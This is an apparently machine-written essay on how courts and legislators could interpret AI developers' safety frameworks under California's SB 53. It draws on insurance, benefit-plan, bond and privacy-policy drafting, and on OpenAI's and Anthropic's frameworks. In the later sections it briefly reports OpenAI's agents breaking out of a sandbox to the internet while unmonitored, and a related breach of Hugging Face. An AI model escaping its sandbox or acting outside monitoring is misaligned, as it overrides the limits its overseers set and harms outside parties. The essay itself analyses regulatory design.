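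Under a strict reading of "sufficient", the court asks for the $90 million filter. The developer then risks a penalty whenever it correctly installs the cheaper one. A strategic developer, by contrast, installs only what it has to. With F = 150, the two face these average costs:

| Average cost in millions of dollars | Strategic developer | Honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, q = 0.3 | 11 | 31.5 |
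| Vague, q = 0.9 | 29 | 40.5 |
| Clear and lenient | 15 | 40 |
| Clear and demanding | 25 | 45 |

The honest developer behaves the same way under the vague and lenient clauses, but the stricter rule raises the cost of its vague clause by $9 million. The lenient clause is then slightly cheaper, so the developer publishes it, even though it promises much less than the developer intends to do. The strategic developer now publishes the same clause, so a reader could no longer tell the two apart.

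A definite procedure could avoid this. The developer might write, "Within 30 days of a test that shows a model has crossed the threshold, and before any release, our safety committee will publish the figure our filter must meet." Anyone can check whether the committee did so. If readers penalize this clause no more than a vague one, and courts accept it as clear, the honest developer pays $27 million, much less than for any other clause at q = 0.9. The strategic developer would like it too, because it can later publish a low figure, at an average cost of $9.5 million. But readers could then tell the two companies apart by their figures.

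Outsiders can also look for signs that vagueness is a tactic. In *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, Shavell (2006) derived that a specific term is worth writing when the chance of the event it covers exceeds the cost of writing the term divided by the cost of later proving in court what the parties would have wanted. If a term costs $100,000 to write and the proof costs $2 million, it makes sense to leave out events with a chance of 5 percent or less. In the filter example the chance is 50 percent, so saving effort doesn't explain the missing figure.

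Not knowing the right figure might still excuse a developer's vague promise. Working out the figure can take much more work than writing it down, and Kornhauser and MacLeod observe that nobody knows what a new term is worth before exploring it. A developer with an internal rule of 95 in 100 has already done that work, so it loses the excuse if the state finds the rule in its records. If the state instead finds months of inconclusive tests, the developer probably didn't know the figure.

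### What the economics of contracts adds

Economists have studied how courts' readings affect drafting, but mainly for contracts between parties who share the gains. Posner studies how more detail in a contract reduces the later cost of disputes about its meaning. That saving hardly affects the developer's choice, because a legal bill of $5 million for every challenge would add only $1 million to the average cost of the vague clause.

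Shavell's model is closer to the developer's problem. Each term costs something to write, and the parties know how courts will interpret the terms. They write in more detail when courts enforce their words literally or interpret them against their wishes, and in less detail when they can trust courts to give them what they wanted. This supports the first half of the case for a strict reading, which is that parties write more when they expect an unwelcome interpretation.

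But Shavell counts the extra writing as a cost. In one of his examples, a homeowner orders an oak floor without mentioning exceptions, but might prefer maple if a shortage delayed the oak by six months. If a court infers this, the homeowner doesn't have to list every possible difficulty. By the same logic, a court should read "sufficient safeguards" leniently, as the companies that write it would like.

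That conclusion doesn't carry over to safety frameworks, because the courts Shavell describes try to maximize the gains of the people who made the contract. The public is not a party to a framework, and the developer's costs don't include the harm from a weak filter. Detail is also worth more in a framework than in an order for a floor, since outsiders need it to judge what the company is doing. Shavell notes that some of his results fail when one party knows more than the other. For example, he would generally let parties tell courts not to interpret a term, but not necessarily when a borrower has misjudged how far a mortgage rate could rise.

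His model also leaves out ambiguous language, because it assumes that everyone understands each written term the same way. It covers gaps and overly general terms but not a dispute about what "deploying" means. Kornhauser and MacLeod found that most economic models assume a perfectly drafted contract, and that there is little economic analysis of ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible terms. The prediction that contra proferentem would make developers write more clearly therefore rests on an analogy with these models and on evidence from industries whose drafters have faced the rule.

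Other economists defend leaving contract terms vague. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that when a court can't verify some parts of performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even if a court could verify them. Suppose a buyer can see that a supplier's work has become careless but couldn't prove it to a judge. If the contract leaves the size of next year's order open, the buyer can respond by ordering less. A fixed quantity would remove that threat. The economist Eric Rasmusen describes the omitted term as a weapon for a party who would otherwise be vulnerable to the other's opportunism.

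Vague wording in a safety framework gives freedom to the developer, although the public is the vulnerable party. Bernheim and Whinston's argument therefore supports vagueness in the state's response better than vagueness in the developer's promises. SB 53 already gives the state some flexibility, because its penalties vary with severity. An Attorney General who suspects careless testing but can't prove it could seek the full penalty for a breach that is easy to prove, such as a missed deadline.

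Rasmusen gives another reason for omitting terms, and it is a stronger objection to demanding figures from developers. If a contract specifies only what people can measure, the parties may put all their effort into that. A developer that has promised to stop 99 dangerous requests in 100 has a strong reason to train its filter on the kinds of requests in the test. It has less reason to pay experts to look for attacks that the test doesn't include, although a determined attacker may use those.

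## What other drafters did when courts read their wording strictly

Courts have read the wording of insurers, employers, bond lawyers and software companies in ways those drafters disliked. Some then clarified the text, while others promised less, gave themselves discretion or left it alone for years. Their responses are some of the best evidence on whether a strict reading would make AI developers write more clearly.

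### Insurers that kept the unclear clause

Insurers have kept some phrases for decades after courts first found them ambiguous, even though contra proferentem should be most likely to work in consumer insurance, where courts apply what Schwarcz (2025) calls a comparatively muscular version of it. Boardman (2006) tried to explain why insurers keep such phrases in *Contra Proferentem*.

One of Boardman's examples is a Delaware county that blocked a property company's building plans. The company sued, and the county asked its insurer to cover the claim under a clause about "invasion of the right of private occupancy". Insurers had used that wording for at least 20 years while courts disagreed about whether it included planning decisions. In 2001, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit found the clause ambiguous and sided with the county. The court could not think why insurers had never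 clarified it.

Boardman argues that insurers "care more that a clause have a fixed meaning than a particular meaning". Suppose an insurer charges for one kind of loss and a court decides the policy also covers a second. The insurer loses money that year but can charge for both the next year. The old wording now has a known meaning and cost, whereas a new clause would probably lead to new lawsuits in every state.

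Disagreement among the states doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose courts in a third of states read the clause narrowly, courts in another third read it broadly, and the rest have not ruled. Many courts treat a split among other courts as evidence of ambiguity, so the insurer can expect at least half of the undecided states to choose the broad reading. It can then predict the outcome in five-sixths of the states while keeping the same wording.

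The way insurers draft makes them still less likely to change their wording. Many use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also pools their records of losses. An insurer that writes its own clause makes those records less useful for setting its prices. Its executives also risk blame that they would avoid by using the industry's form. Boardman expects insurers to redraft mainly when a court makes them cover a risk they can't afford to insure.

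Keeping the clause hurts policyholders who don't know the case law. They pay a premium for the broader coverage but may never claim it, because they can't tell from the text that they have it. Similarly, if a court decided that "deploying" included in-house use and the developer kept the word in its safety framework, the developer would owe the extra assessments, but an ordinary reader of the framework still wouldn't know that.

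Boardman also blames the courts, some of which protect a policyholder's "reasonable expectations" even when the policy clearly contradicts them, on the theory that nobody reads policies. An insurer gains nothing by writing clearly for a court that will disregard clear wording. The same problem arose in the filter example when courts often misread clear promises.

Boardman's article supports its argument with cases but doesn't measure how often insurers keep a criticized clause. Insurers have rewritten many such clauses.

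### Forty years of revisions to one home insurance policy

ISO made major revisions to its standard homeowners policy, HO3, in 1975, 1984, 1990, 1999 and 2010. In *The Role of Courts in the Evolution of Standard Form Contracts*, Schwarcz (2021) divided each version into separate terms, several hundred in the later ones, and recorded whether each change widened coverage, narrowed it or had a mixed effect. Research assistants then searched for cases in which the parties had disputed the old wording of the changed terms, and did the same for 50 randomly chosen unchanged terms from each revision.

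| | Reworded terms | Unchanged terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases per term, lowest and highest revision | 1.8 to 4.5 | 0.93 to 1.88 |
| Share with at least one case | 58% | 43% |
| Share with at least one clear win for a policyholder | 44% | 21% |

Overall, the terms that ISO reworded had about twice as many court cases as the terms it left unchanged. Insurers won almost half of the cases about terms that ISO later reworded, so ISO didn't wait for a long run of defeats. It rewrote the policy's limits on coverage for collapsed buildings several times after unfavorable rulings. When courts made insurers pay for losses that had one covered cause and one uncovered cause, ISO added language to prevent that. The policy grew from eight pages in 1971 to 24 in 2010.

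Much of this new clarity limited coverage. In each revision, 32 to 63 percent of the reworded terms plainly narrowed coverage, while 17 to 35 percent plainly widened it. The terms that widened coverage had been the subject of only slightly more court cases than the unchanged terms. Schwarcz's explanation, which fits Boardman's account, is that an insurer that accepts a court's generous reading can keep the old wording, so it redrafts mostly when it wants a different result.

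The study shows a correlation, and a badly written term might attract both lawsuits and revisions. Schwarcz replies that ISO would have fixed such terms early, whereas the link between cases and changes seemed to strengthen over time. A harder problem is that courts could apply contra proferentem to every term in the study. ISO might have responded to costly litigation in much the same way if courts had chosen the best reading instead. The study also doesn't measure how often a ruling failed to produce a change, and many of the unchanged terms had been litigated too.

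### Drafters with their own wording

Most states can refuse to approve a homeowners policy, and insurance agents and trade publications study each revision of the HO3 form. According to Schwarcz, this scrutiny explains why so many changes to the form were compromises. A regulator who sees a clear exclusion for mold, for instance, can demand an exception for mold that the homeowner could not have prevented. No California official can bargain with an AI developer in this way, so AI developers are more like the insurers that abandoned the standard form.

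Schwarcz (2011), in *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies*, collected homeowners policies from 24 insurance groups in six states. The groups included the country's 13 largest, which had more than two-thirds of the market. Schwarcz then scored 16 groups' policies on about 200 terms, adding a point for each term more generous than the standard form, HO3, and subtracting a point for each less generous one. Five policies were much less generous than HO3 and three were more generous. One insurer in the wider sample paid at most $1,000 for damage from an electrical surge, however many appliances the surge destroyed.

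These insurers chose wording like the clear and lenient clause in the filter example. This did little harm to their reputations because customers generally couldn't see a policy until they had bought it. But the study doesn't show that strict courts caused the cuts. Many of the cuts went beyond fixing ambiguous terms, and an insurer always has a reason to pay out less if customers won't notice. Schwarcz also scored the policies alone, and they came from states whose regulators agreed to help.

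The same study disputes Boardman's claim that insurers can accept almost any settled meaning. Some coverage encourages carelessness or attracts risky customers, so it costs more than buyers will pay. In those cases insurers care which meaning a court chooses, and AI developers probably would too. A duty to assess every model before in-house use would delay each new model, and a developer can't charge the public a premium to make up for the delay.

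Software companies write their own license agreements, as AI developers write their own frameworks. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor compared 32 terms in the licenses of 247 companies in 2003 and 2010. By Schwarcz's account, only about 40 percent of the companies had materially changed at least one term. Companies were more likely to adopt terms that courts enforced and to drop terms that courts rejected. On average, the changes favored the seller and made the licenses longer.

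In 2011, the Supreme Court gave franchisors and other companies a different opportunity by making it easier to block class actions through arbitration clauses. Commentators expected a rush to add these clauses, but over the next two years the share of franchise agreements with one rose by only 1 to 5 percent, depending on the sample. Inertia is a poor explanation, because about 80 percent of the franchisors changed some other term in 2011 or 2012. Some may have preferred to keep the option of going to court.

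### Benefit plans and the discretion clause

Employers that run benefit plans found a way to avoid strict readings without making their plans clearer. In 1980, the tire company Firestone sold several plants, and workers who kept their jobs under the new owner claimed severance pay. Firestone, which ran the severance plan and paid for it from its own funds, decided that a sale was not the kind of job loss the plan covered.

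In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should decide disputes over denied employee benefits afresh, without deferring to the plan's administrator, unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or to interpret the terms. If it does, a judge asks only whether the decision was reasonable. The ruling worked like a penalty default, because employers lost deference unless they wrote a clause giving themselves discretion. But the clause could be a single sentence, and employees didn't have to agree to it. Such clauses soon became standard.

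The clause also protected employers from contra proferentem. In 2007, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit said that drafters must "draft plans that reasonable people can understand or pay for ambiguity" (quoted in Boardman 2019). But the same court had ruled in *Kimber v. Thiokol* (1999) that contra proferentem doesn't apply when the administrator has discretion to interpret the plan. An employer could therefore keep its unclear terms, without courts reading them against it, by adding one clear sentence about who interprets the plan.

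State insurance regulators then opposed the clause itself. Many employers buy insurance to fund their benefits, and states control what insurance policies may contain. In 2002, the regulators' national association adopted a model law against discretion clauses in health insurance, and in 2004 extended it to disability insurance. More than 20 states later banned or restricted the clauses. Insurers argued that federal benefits law overrode the bans, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Standard Insurance v. Morrison* (2009), a case from Montana.

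Two 2017 cases about Boeing's disability benefits show how far California's ban reaches. In *Orzechowski v. Boeing*, the Ninth Circuit applied the ban even though the discretion clause was in Boeing's own plan document rather than in the insurance policy that funded the benefits. In *Williby v. Aetna*, Boeing paid the benefits itself. Federal law exempts self-funded plans from state insurance regulation, so the ban did not apply and the administrator kept its discretion.

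The bans changed how judges review a refusal, but it is less clear how many more claimants won. Counting court victories before and after a ban would be misleading, because insurers that expect a judge to decide afresh may settle their weakest cases. The bans may also affect precedent, because judges who decide only whether a refusal was reasonable don't have to settle what the words mean. Schwarcz's 2011 study lists discretion clauses among the reasons health insurers gain less than home insurers from keeping familiar wording.

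OpenAI's framework already has such a clause, the one about "holistic judgment". If California's courts began to read frameworks strictly, other developers could quickly copy it. The states that banned discretion clauses in insurance could do so because they already regulated the content of policies, but California does not regulate the content of frameworks in that way.

### Bond lawyers and the pari passu clause

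The best-known case of drafters who left their wording unchanged comes from government bonds. These contracts usually promise that the bonds will rank "pari passu", Latin for "in equal step", with the government's other debts. In September 2000, in a dispute between Peru and the hedge fund Elliott Associates, a Brussels court read the clause in an unexpected way and ordered Peru not to pay its favored creditors unless it also paid a proportionate share to all creditors of equal rank. Peru settled to avoid a default. The ruling strengthened the bargaining position of holdouts, creditors who reject a debt-reduction deal and demand full payment.

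Neither governments nor most of their lenders wanted this result, and a sentence in each new contract could have ruled it out. For *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott drew on more than 200 interviews to find out why lawyers did not add one, and studied more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts. According to the book's abstract, the drafters did not try to clarify the clause in over 90 percent of the contracts issued after the ruling.

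Gulati and Scott blame the business model of large law firms, which depends on handling many deals quickly. In the book's first chapter, *A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, a lawyer describes a computer program that lets a junior colleague produce a contract in three and a half minutes. Lawyers who work this way have little reason to ask what an old clause means. *Pari Passu Clauses as Skeuomorphs* (Baird, 2017) compares the pari passu clause to a design feature that survives after losing its function, like the fake stitching on a plastic car seat.

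The stakes rose in 2011, when New York courts began to apply a similar reading against Argentina. Meaningful revisions still did not appear until late 2014, according to *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017). In the meantime, governments issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected clause. The revised clauses expressly rejected the courts' reading (*Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation*, 2017). *Pari Passu as a Weapon and the Changes to Sovereign Debt Boilerplate* (Newfield, 2016) describes the change as rapid once it began.

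The delay was partly a problem of coordination. In August 2014, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause that everyone could adopt at once. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019), a later study of company transactions, found that drafters widely change a standard clause when an industry-wide event signals that others are about to do the same. Acting alone can be risky because one lawyer's edit to a standard form can go unnoticed for years until somebody uses it in a dispute, as *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) warns.

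The courts in these cases were not applying contra proferentem, and the law firms that chose the wording didn't bear the losses. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a drafter would respond if it bore the penalty itself. But it does show that experienced lawyers don't always change a sentence after a harmful ruling, even when the fix is easy.

### Privacy policies under a duty to be clear

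The European Union took a more direct approach to vague privacy policies. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to explain their use of personal data in "clear and plain language". European regulators advised companies to avoid words such as "may", "might" and "often". In January 2019, the French regulator fined Google €50 million, partly because Google had been too vague about its purposes for using personal data. Because the vagueness was itself a violation, the regulator didn't have to read the policy strictly.

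*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal, Harkous and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the regulation took effect. The later versions were considerably longer and covered more of the companies' practices. They were also more specific on average, though some became less specific as they covered new subjects. Software classified the text, so the results are better evidence of a general trend than of what any one policy promised. Companies outside Europe revised their policies too, which makes it hard to separate the law's effect from a worldwide change in drafting.

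The privacy study suggests that even if SB 53 required developers to be specific, some would cover its list of subjects with loose sentences.

### How closely AI developers resemble these drafters

Whether a drafter responds to a court's ruling seems to depend on who bears the loss and who has to agree to new wording.

| Drafter | Is the wording shared with rivals? | Who bears the cost of an adverse reading? | Who has to approve a change? |
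|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers using the ISO form | Yes | The insurer, until it can raise premiums | State regulators, in most states |
| Insurers with their own forms | Partly | The insurer, until it can raise premiums | State regulators, often with less scrutiny |
| Employers with self-funded benefit plans | The discretion clause often is | The employer | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Bond lawyers | Yes | Governments and most of their lenders | Both sides of the deal |
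| Software and website companies | Mostly not | The company | Nobody |
| AI developers under SB 53 | Mostly not | The developer | Nobody |

Insurers and bond lawyers had reasons for not changing their wording that mostly don't apply to AI developers. Boardman's insurers kept unclear clauses because dozens of courts had settled what they meant. A handful of developers with different frameworks will produce few rulings, so their phrases are unlikely to acquire a settled meaning worth keeping. Developers also don't share a form that they would have to change together. They must review their frameworks every year anyway, and the staff who write the frameworks presumably know what is in them. This could change if developers start to copy one another's phrases. Each ruling would then affect more companies, but each company would also have a reason to wait for the others.

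Developers would therefore probably respond to a strict ruling faster than ISO, which took between six and 11 years to issue each new version of its policy. But their new wording might not be a clearer promise. The software companies and the employers were similarly free to rewrite their terms, and most of their changes protected themselves. Zhu's study of framework revisions suggests that developers were already starting to do the same before any court had interpreted a framework.

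Home insurers could cut coverage without being noticed, but a watchdog group can compare a developer's published framework with last year's version. If a developer replaced "sufficient safeguards" with a promise to stop half of dangerous requests, journalists would probably report the figure. A discretion clause would attract less attention because it contains no figure to criticize and can sound like a commitment to careful judgment. Developers are therefore most likely to copy what employers did after *Firestone*, unless a legislature or regulator limits discretion clauses first.

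## Ways a developer could avoid a strict reading, and rules that would close them

Employers escaped strict readings of their benefit plans by adding a single sentence that gave the plan's administrator discretion. AI developers can do the same. They can also amend a promise they are about to break, keep their more ambitious promises in a document that SB 53 doesn't cover, or promise less. Lawmakers could block each of these escapes, but they would need more than one rule to block them all.

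### Discretion clauses

Anthropic and OpenAI already reserve important safety decisions for themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same "holistic judgment" clause as its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tailors its safeguards to each model "as appropriate". It also "may" consult outside experts, so releasing a model without outside advice would not break a promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several clauses that begin "if we determine" or "if we conclude". For example, Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, but a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold. The officer in charge of the policy also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This last clause is the closest to what employers wrote,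 because it covers the meaning of the words as well as the facts. OpenAI had no such clause to rely on in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some discretion clauses are easier to check than others. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if it determines that models could replace its whole research staff at a cost within a factor of five, or that automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Under the policy's arithmetic, if computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement a year, normal progress is ninefold a year, and doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. A judge could compare Anthropic's determination with figures like these, but would have nothing to compare it with if the clause only called for "holistic judgment".

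California could ban discretion clauses, as many states did for insurers, but a ban might achieve less against AI developers. If a law struck the words "we determine that" from "We will add safeguards where we determine that the risk warrants them", the remaining promise would still be vague, and a court would have to decide how much risk is enough. Some discretion is also justified, because somebody has to weigh evidence beyond test scores. OpenAI points out that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score on them doesn't prove that the model has it.

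A reasonableness test would leave the decision with the developer but let a court review it. Its effect would depend heavily on the wording. Suppose six of ten evaluations suggest that a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and executives find that it hasn't. If the test is whether a reasonable developer could have made that finding, the company needs only a plausible criticism of the six evaluations. Employers won roughly this kind of lenient review. If the test is what a careful developer would have found, and the company bears the burden of proof, it has to persuade the judge that the other four evaluations deserved more weight. The law would also have to require the company to record its reasons before the release. Otherwise, its lawyers could supply better ones later.

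The stricter test would turn some cases into contests between technical experts, and staff might become reluctant to put their doubts in writing. Developers would probably object to losing flexibility. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic praised it for preserving that flexibility. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That assumption supports a reasonableness test, but the paper recommends broad principles only if regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. Under SB 53, the first outsider to examine a decision might be a judge, years later.

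### Changing the text

SB 53 lets a developer publish a material change to its framework up to 30 days after making it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Suppose a developer drops a required test on March 1, releases an untested model on March 10 and publishes the new text on March 31. On March 10, the published framework still required the test. The act doesn't specify which version governs. A court could hold the developer to the published version, but the legislature could remove the doubt by providing that no change takes effect before publication.

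This rule would be very little burden for developers. Anthropic already promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, although no law requires this. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows the full 30 days for publishing a new version.

The same rule would cover explanations in release documents, such as OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex. These explanations might still support a fair-notice defense, but they wouldn't change the promise.

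A developer could still weaken its text first and act afterwards. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of more dangerous models. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. A rule that applies the text published at the time of the conduct would have used the weaker version. A 30-day waiting period before such changes take effect would have required Anthropic to meet the old standard or delay the release by about three weeks.

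A waiting period would make a developer keep running a test for another month after discovering that it is useless, and somebody would have to decide which changes count as weakening. A company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic, which published five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, could spend much of the year waiting. Letting stronger promises take effect at once would reduce the burden, but many revisions strengthen one promise and weaken another.

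Readers also have to be able to find the changes. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had altered an early promise about ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, without highlighting this on its version-history page, although a marked-up copy linked from that page did discuss the change. SB 53 already requires a justification for each material change, and requiring a list of every weakened promise would add little work. Companies that leave such changes out of their own summaries, as Zhu found they usually do, would have the most to lose.

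On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger revision. It said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the text no longer fits the systems it builds. Outside organizations are to take part, according to The Next Web. It is less clear who is responsible inside the company. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI was still using the old text on September 1, when it applied the framework's Critical threshold to Astra.

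OpenAI can use the rewrite to define "all severity levels" and "halt further development." But it made its most definite August commitments in the announcement, not the framework. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as Sol. Unless the new framework includes these figures, OpenAI can change them without amending the framework.

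### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two frameworks. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control, as well as how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, and identifies it as "our Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

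A company may reasonably want a place to set ambitious goals without risking a penalty for missing them, but readers may then give it credit for promises that nobody can enforce. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly", and in the same post it kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026, it dropped that policy's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It did so openly, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. But if the act does not cover the policy, Anthropic had no obligations to California under the act when it made this change.

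OpenAI's two documents differ on several of the points that its critics have argued about.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous cyber level | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in almost the same words |
| What OpenAI must do at that level | Halt further development until it has specified the necessary standards | Not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless it adds mitigations |
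| Protection against misalignment in highly capable cyber models | Required for large-scale internal deployment | No specific requirement |
| Models covered | Some safeguards apply during development | Models deployed externally and "in some cases internally" |

SB 53 clearly binds each company to the document it has named for compliance. The state could argue that the voluntary documents are binding too. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That definition fits the Preparedness Framework well, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that its two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices".

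But the companies have the better argument. The act requires a developer to write and comply with "a" framework, and neither voluntary document relies on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy expressly leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents. A judge would probably accept a company's choice of document as long as it covers all ten topics in the act.

OpenAI's chosen document may not cover all ten topics by itself. Internal governance is one of them, and for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, the document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI relies on the appendix to satisfy the act, the state has a good argument that the appendix is part of the binding framework.

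SB 53 took effect on January 1, almost five months before OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework was therefore the most likely candidate for the binding text during the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The new framework had replaced it by the July breach, which probably explains why Nolan described the Preparedness Framework differently in February and July. If the Preparedness Framework was binding until May 28, replacing it was arguably a material change that OpenAI had to justify publicly. OpenAI's short announcement does not mention that any promise would lose legal force.

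The state could also argue that the new document covers too few models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only, and OpenAI applies its processes to internal models only "in some cases". The act requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models and makes no exception for internal ones, so a framework that leaves some of them out may not comply.

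The legal document is sometimes the stronger one. In its list of security measures, OpenAI writes that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing connections) and that its environments "are continuously monitored". Six weeks after publication, OpenAI's agents broke out to the internet while nobody was monitoring the research model. OpenAI could answer that the sandbox existed until the agents defeated it, and that these passages are about thieves and disloyal staff. Even so, a plain description of current practice gives the state more to enforce than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

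The act partly covers voluntary documents, because its ban on false or misleading statements applies to anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would take a legal risk if its voluntary policy described a safeguard that it knew it didn't have.

A legislature could close the gap by treating everything a developer publishes about managing catastrophic risk as part of its framework. Companies would then have good reason to delete their voluntary documents. Anthropic's policy, for instance, commits it to publishing a roadmap of "ambitious but achievable" safety goals and grading its own progress. If missing a goal could bring a penalty, Anthropic would set easier ones.

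A milder rule would require each developer to list publicly which promises in its voluntary document do not bind it under SB 53. This would take some staff time and leave the company free to set goals. Companies would dislike the rule because the list would look like promises they reserve the right to break, but readers need that information.

### Required content

A developer with a single binding document can still put very little in it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers but attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. Most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory". Whatever method of interpretation readers use, they can't reliably infer a safeguard from a tier that doesn't mention one.

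California could require every framework to name a test for each threshold, the score that counts as crossing it and the safeguards that follow. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows that a developer can write such a clause. METR, which evaluates AI models, drafted it for an imaginary developer and doesn't endorse its terms. In the draft, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before release, it must also arrange to verify the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber capabilities.

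Figures like these go out of date quickly. In February 2026, government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, so an eight-hour threshold would probably cover every leading model by now. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can become outdated and encourage box-ticking, although they are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty. They would start mostly with principles and add rules over time. A law that only requires developers to state a figure avoids part of the problem, because each company can update its own, but a company could still choose a low one.

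Industry groups would resist these rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53 even after legislators had simplified the bill's disclosures. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the act the year before and was the first major lab to call for changes to it. The act's reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach, since they mostly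 apply only to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic damage.

The proposal would replace some of the commitments a developer now writes for itself with a duty written by the legislature, but that duty would also be vague in places. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, but the takeover of OpenAI's own package server in late June probably doesn't, even though it was an early warning of the breach.

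Some of the criticism concerns competition. Darren Kimura, who heads the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had told Governor Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb the compliance costs that large firms can. The objection has limited force while the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but Kimura was also considering what would happen if the duties were later extended to smaller developers.

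### Fallback terms

A rule requiring certain content makes an incomplete framework unlawful but doesn't settle which safeguards the developer owes until the framework is complete. A fallback term would settle that. Bradley Karkkainen calls such terms "regulatory penalty defaults". In environmental law, a landowner or company usually knows more than the agency about its site and what protection would cost, and gains nothing by sharing the information. Karkkainen's answer is to set a requirement so strict that few would want to live under it, and to let anyone who offers a detailed plan avoid it.

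The Endangered Species Act works this way. It forbids harming a protected animal, which can include destroying the habitat the animal needs. A landowner who wants to log or build anyway can apply for a permit, but must submit a conservation plan that describes the likely harm, the steps to reduce it and the money to pay for them. The government approved only 14 plans in the first ten years. Approvals later rose into the hundreds, helped by the Interior Department's 1994 promise not to demand more land or money from landowners who kept to their plans. The prohibition alone hadn't been enough, because landowners also wanted to know that a plan would protect them.

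California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, sets a default that is often too mild. A business must warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Some businesses investigated or changed their products, but many others put up a warning sign because it was cheaper than investigating the risk.

A fallback term for a cyber threshold could use METR's figures but would have to specify the safeguards more precisely. RAND, a research institute, has published lists of controls for five levels of model-weight security, and the draft below uses the list for the third level.

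> This section applies unless a framework names a test for dangerous cyber capability, the score at which a model reaches the threshold, and the safeguards that follow. When this section applies, a model reaches the threshold if it solves at least half of the eight-hour tasks in a set published by the Department of Technology. Before releasing such a model or using it extensively in-house, the developer must adopt every control on RAND's list for Security Level 3 and verify the identity of each user with access to advanced cyber capabilities.

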